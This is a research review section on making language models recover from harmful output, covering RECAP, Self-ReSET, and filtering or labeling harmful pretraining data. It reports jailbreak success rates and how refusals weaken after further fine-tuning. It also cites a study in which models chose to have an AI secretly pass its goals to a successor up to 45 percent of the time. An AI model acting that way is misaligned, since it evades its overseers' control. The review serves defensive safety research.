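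A model's response can also start safely and become harmful later. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) studied a model after additional training on harmful data. On nine of the ten requests where the model's initial tendency to refuse was between 30 and 60 percent, it began with a refusal and then produced harmful content. The proposed remedy is to train on the complete refusal as well as the decision to refuse.

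### Practicing on flawed reasoning

Reasoning models have more chances to make mistakes and recover from them before they answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested how easily poor reasoning misleads these models. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the other four continue from there. The average share of safe answers fell from 58 to 37 percent. The safest model's share fell the most, from 72 to 35 percent.

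They then used such openings in a reinforcement learning method called RECAP, which is unrelated to the robot method of the same name described earlier. The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 math problems. Half of the harmful requests came with the start of an unsafe line of reasoning, and half of the harmless requests came with the start of an overcautious one. The model earned a high reward only if it overcame the bad start, and it learned only from the text it wrote itself.

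The table compares this method with the same kind of reinforcement learning without flawed openings.

| Test | 8B model, ordinary | 8B model, flawed openings | 14B model, ordinary | 14B model, flawed openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Same requests, starting from unsafe reasoning | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
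| Helpful answers to harmless requests | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Math problems solved | 82.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

The first row mainly measures whether a model starts to comply, and the ordinary method was already nearly perfect on that measure. The second row measures whether a model stops complying, and there the gap is almost 20 points. The models with recovery training were no less helpful, probably because they were also trained to recover from excessive caution.

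Further experiments showed that the openings had to be flawed. Supplying safe reasoning worked worse than supplying none, because the model could earn its reward by continuing that reasoning and got no practice at correcting unsafe reasoning. Supplying flawed reasoning for every harmful request worked worse than supplying it for only some, because the model no longer learned to start safely by itself, much like a clone trained only on noisy demonstrations. Using flawed openings for a larger share of harmful requests also made the model less helpful on harmless ones.

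All these openings came from other models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that a fixed set of them can't cover the learner's own mistakes, which change as it improves. Their method collects new ones during training:

1. The model reasons about a request while a second model checks each token for safety.
2. If the reasoning becomes unsafe, the program cuts it off at the first unsafe token and stores the part up to that point.
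3. The model later continues from the stored text and earns a reward if its final answer is safe.
4. When the store is full, the program discards the oldest entries.

Unlike in DAgger, no expert demonstrates how to recover, so the learner has to work it out itself. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 3,000 harmful and harmless requests. They report better recovery, especially under unfamiliar attacks, with no loss of helpfulness or math ability. The method depends on the checking model, since the learner gets no practice recovering from unsafe reasoning that the checking model misses.

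*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes searching for the point from which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, then training the model to refuse from there.

### Removing harmful text or labeling it

Language models learn about harmful behavior mainly in pretraining. Developers can filter harmful text out of the pretraining data, or keep it and label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods in small models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. For the labeling method, a classifier marked each sentence as good or bad, and the researchers later asked the model for "good" text, much as with the robot policies that learn from quality labels.

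Labeling reduced the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering also helped, but labeling gave the best balance between low toxicity and general ability. However, according to the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), filtering did better than labeling on a programming test, and penalizing bad text directly held up better against hostile prompts. The toxicity tests measured whether the models produced toxic text, not whether they could stop after starting.

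One argument for keeping harmful text in the training data is that a model needs to have seen it to recognize it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found a small effect of this kind. Removing the most toxic 9 percent of one dataset reduced the model's tendency to write toxic text by about 18 percent and its ability to identify such text by about 1 percent.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues found a larger benefit. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 after different treatments. "Steering" shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

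| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic data made the model more toxic before treatment, but it also made every treatment more effective. Weakly steering the model trained on toxic data produced a lower toxicity score than strongly steering the clean model, and did less damage to general language ability. Li and colleagues found that the model trained on toxic data represented toxicity more distinctly, which would make toxicity easier to suppress without affecting anything else. The benefit of steering shrank when more than 10 percent of the training data was toxic.

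Some of the test prompts already contained toxic text, so this experiment comes closer than a test with ordinary requests to measuring whether a model stops once toxic text has begun. But steering pushes the model away from toxicity at every token, so the result doesn't show that the model would stop without steering. The toxic training data had no labels, so the experiment is evidence for keeping some toxic text, but not evidence that labeling it helps.

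*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering, rewriting and labeling with models of 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, every model received the same safety training and then refused nearly all harmful requests. Further training on harmless math problems weakened the refusals and revealed differences between the models.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
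|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the behavior is harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus labels on harmful text | 8.4% |

The labels are special markers scattered through harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure discards possible continuations that the marker is likely to follow, so the model's ability to recognize harm helps it avoid writing harmful text. Adding the markers only during later fine-tuning worked much less well, and the model answered about 30 percent of harmful requests.

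Filtering alone made the model 5 points less safe, a small change compared with the improvement from rewriting and adding examples. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that, before any safety training, models of this size were least safe if they had seen only safe text. But their other models all received rewritten text and refusals at some point, so this comparison shows the value of those additions, not of leaving harmful text in. The two studies also share several authors and much of their data.

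With ordinary text generation, introducing the additions after the first 20 to 60 percent of pretraining often worked best. With the marker-based search, introducing them from the beginning usually worked best, although the model then refused slightly more harmless requests.

### Where filtering succeeds

Filtering has had its strongest results in removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that might relate to biological threats, 8 to 9 percent of the total. The models did much worse on questions about these threats, with no apparent loss of general ability. They still lacked most of this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

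A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can do less harm even if it never learns to stop harmful behavior. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their input, because filtering had not made them unwilling to use it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests. This would explain why their results differ from those of Maini and colleagues. But the suggestion probably needs qualifying, because filtering also changed a tendency in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026).

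Tice and colleagues gave models with 6.9 billion parameters a choice between a good and a bad action in hypothetical situations, such as whether an AI should secretly pass its own goals on to its successor. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Removing most text about AI, which made up 8 to 9 percent of all documents, reduced this to 31 percent. Keeping that text and adding invented stories and articles about AIs behaving well, equal to about 1 percent of the training data, reduced it to 9 percent. The added texts also explained why the AI had rejected the bad option, so the model learned about bad behavior together with reasons against it.

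Adding examples of AIs behaving badly raised the rate to 51 percent. But after all the models had received the same later training, the model trained on them chose bad actions less often than the unfiltered one. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that bad data can make later training more effective. However, a choice between two actions only tests whether a model starts to misbehave, so it can't show whether the model would stop once it had started.

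Developers can combine these approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and unnecessary personal data out of the pretraining data, then training a separate model on safety and using it as one of two teachers in on-policy distillation.

### Is this the same problem as covariate shift?

Safety training on refusals alone resembles cloning a careful driver. In both cases, ordinary tests don't reveal that recovery examples are missing, and adding them largely solves the problem.

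The resemblance is weaker for the model as a whole, because pretraining data usually includes many harmful texts and their continuations. As with the history of wrong sums, part of the problem is that the model has learned the wrong response.

The model may also be able to respond correctly but fail to do so. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harm grow clearer as a harmful text continues, even when the model keeps writing it. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), a program inserted a short reminder to think safely whenever the reasoning became unsafe. For one model, this cut the success rate of attacks from 63 to 6 percent without retraining, and intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. A short reminder can't teach a model a new skill, so the model must already have been able to answer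 safely. This may be why a few hundred recovery examples had such a large effect.

It is unclear whether filtering pretraining data would remove that ability, because none of these pretraining studies measured how often a model corrects itself without prompting after its own answer becomes harmful. A direct test would be to give filtered and unfiltered models the same safety training, start both partway through harmful answers, and count how often each stops. Repeating the test with recovery examples in the safety training would show whether a model pretrained on little harmful text can still learn to correct itself.
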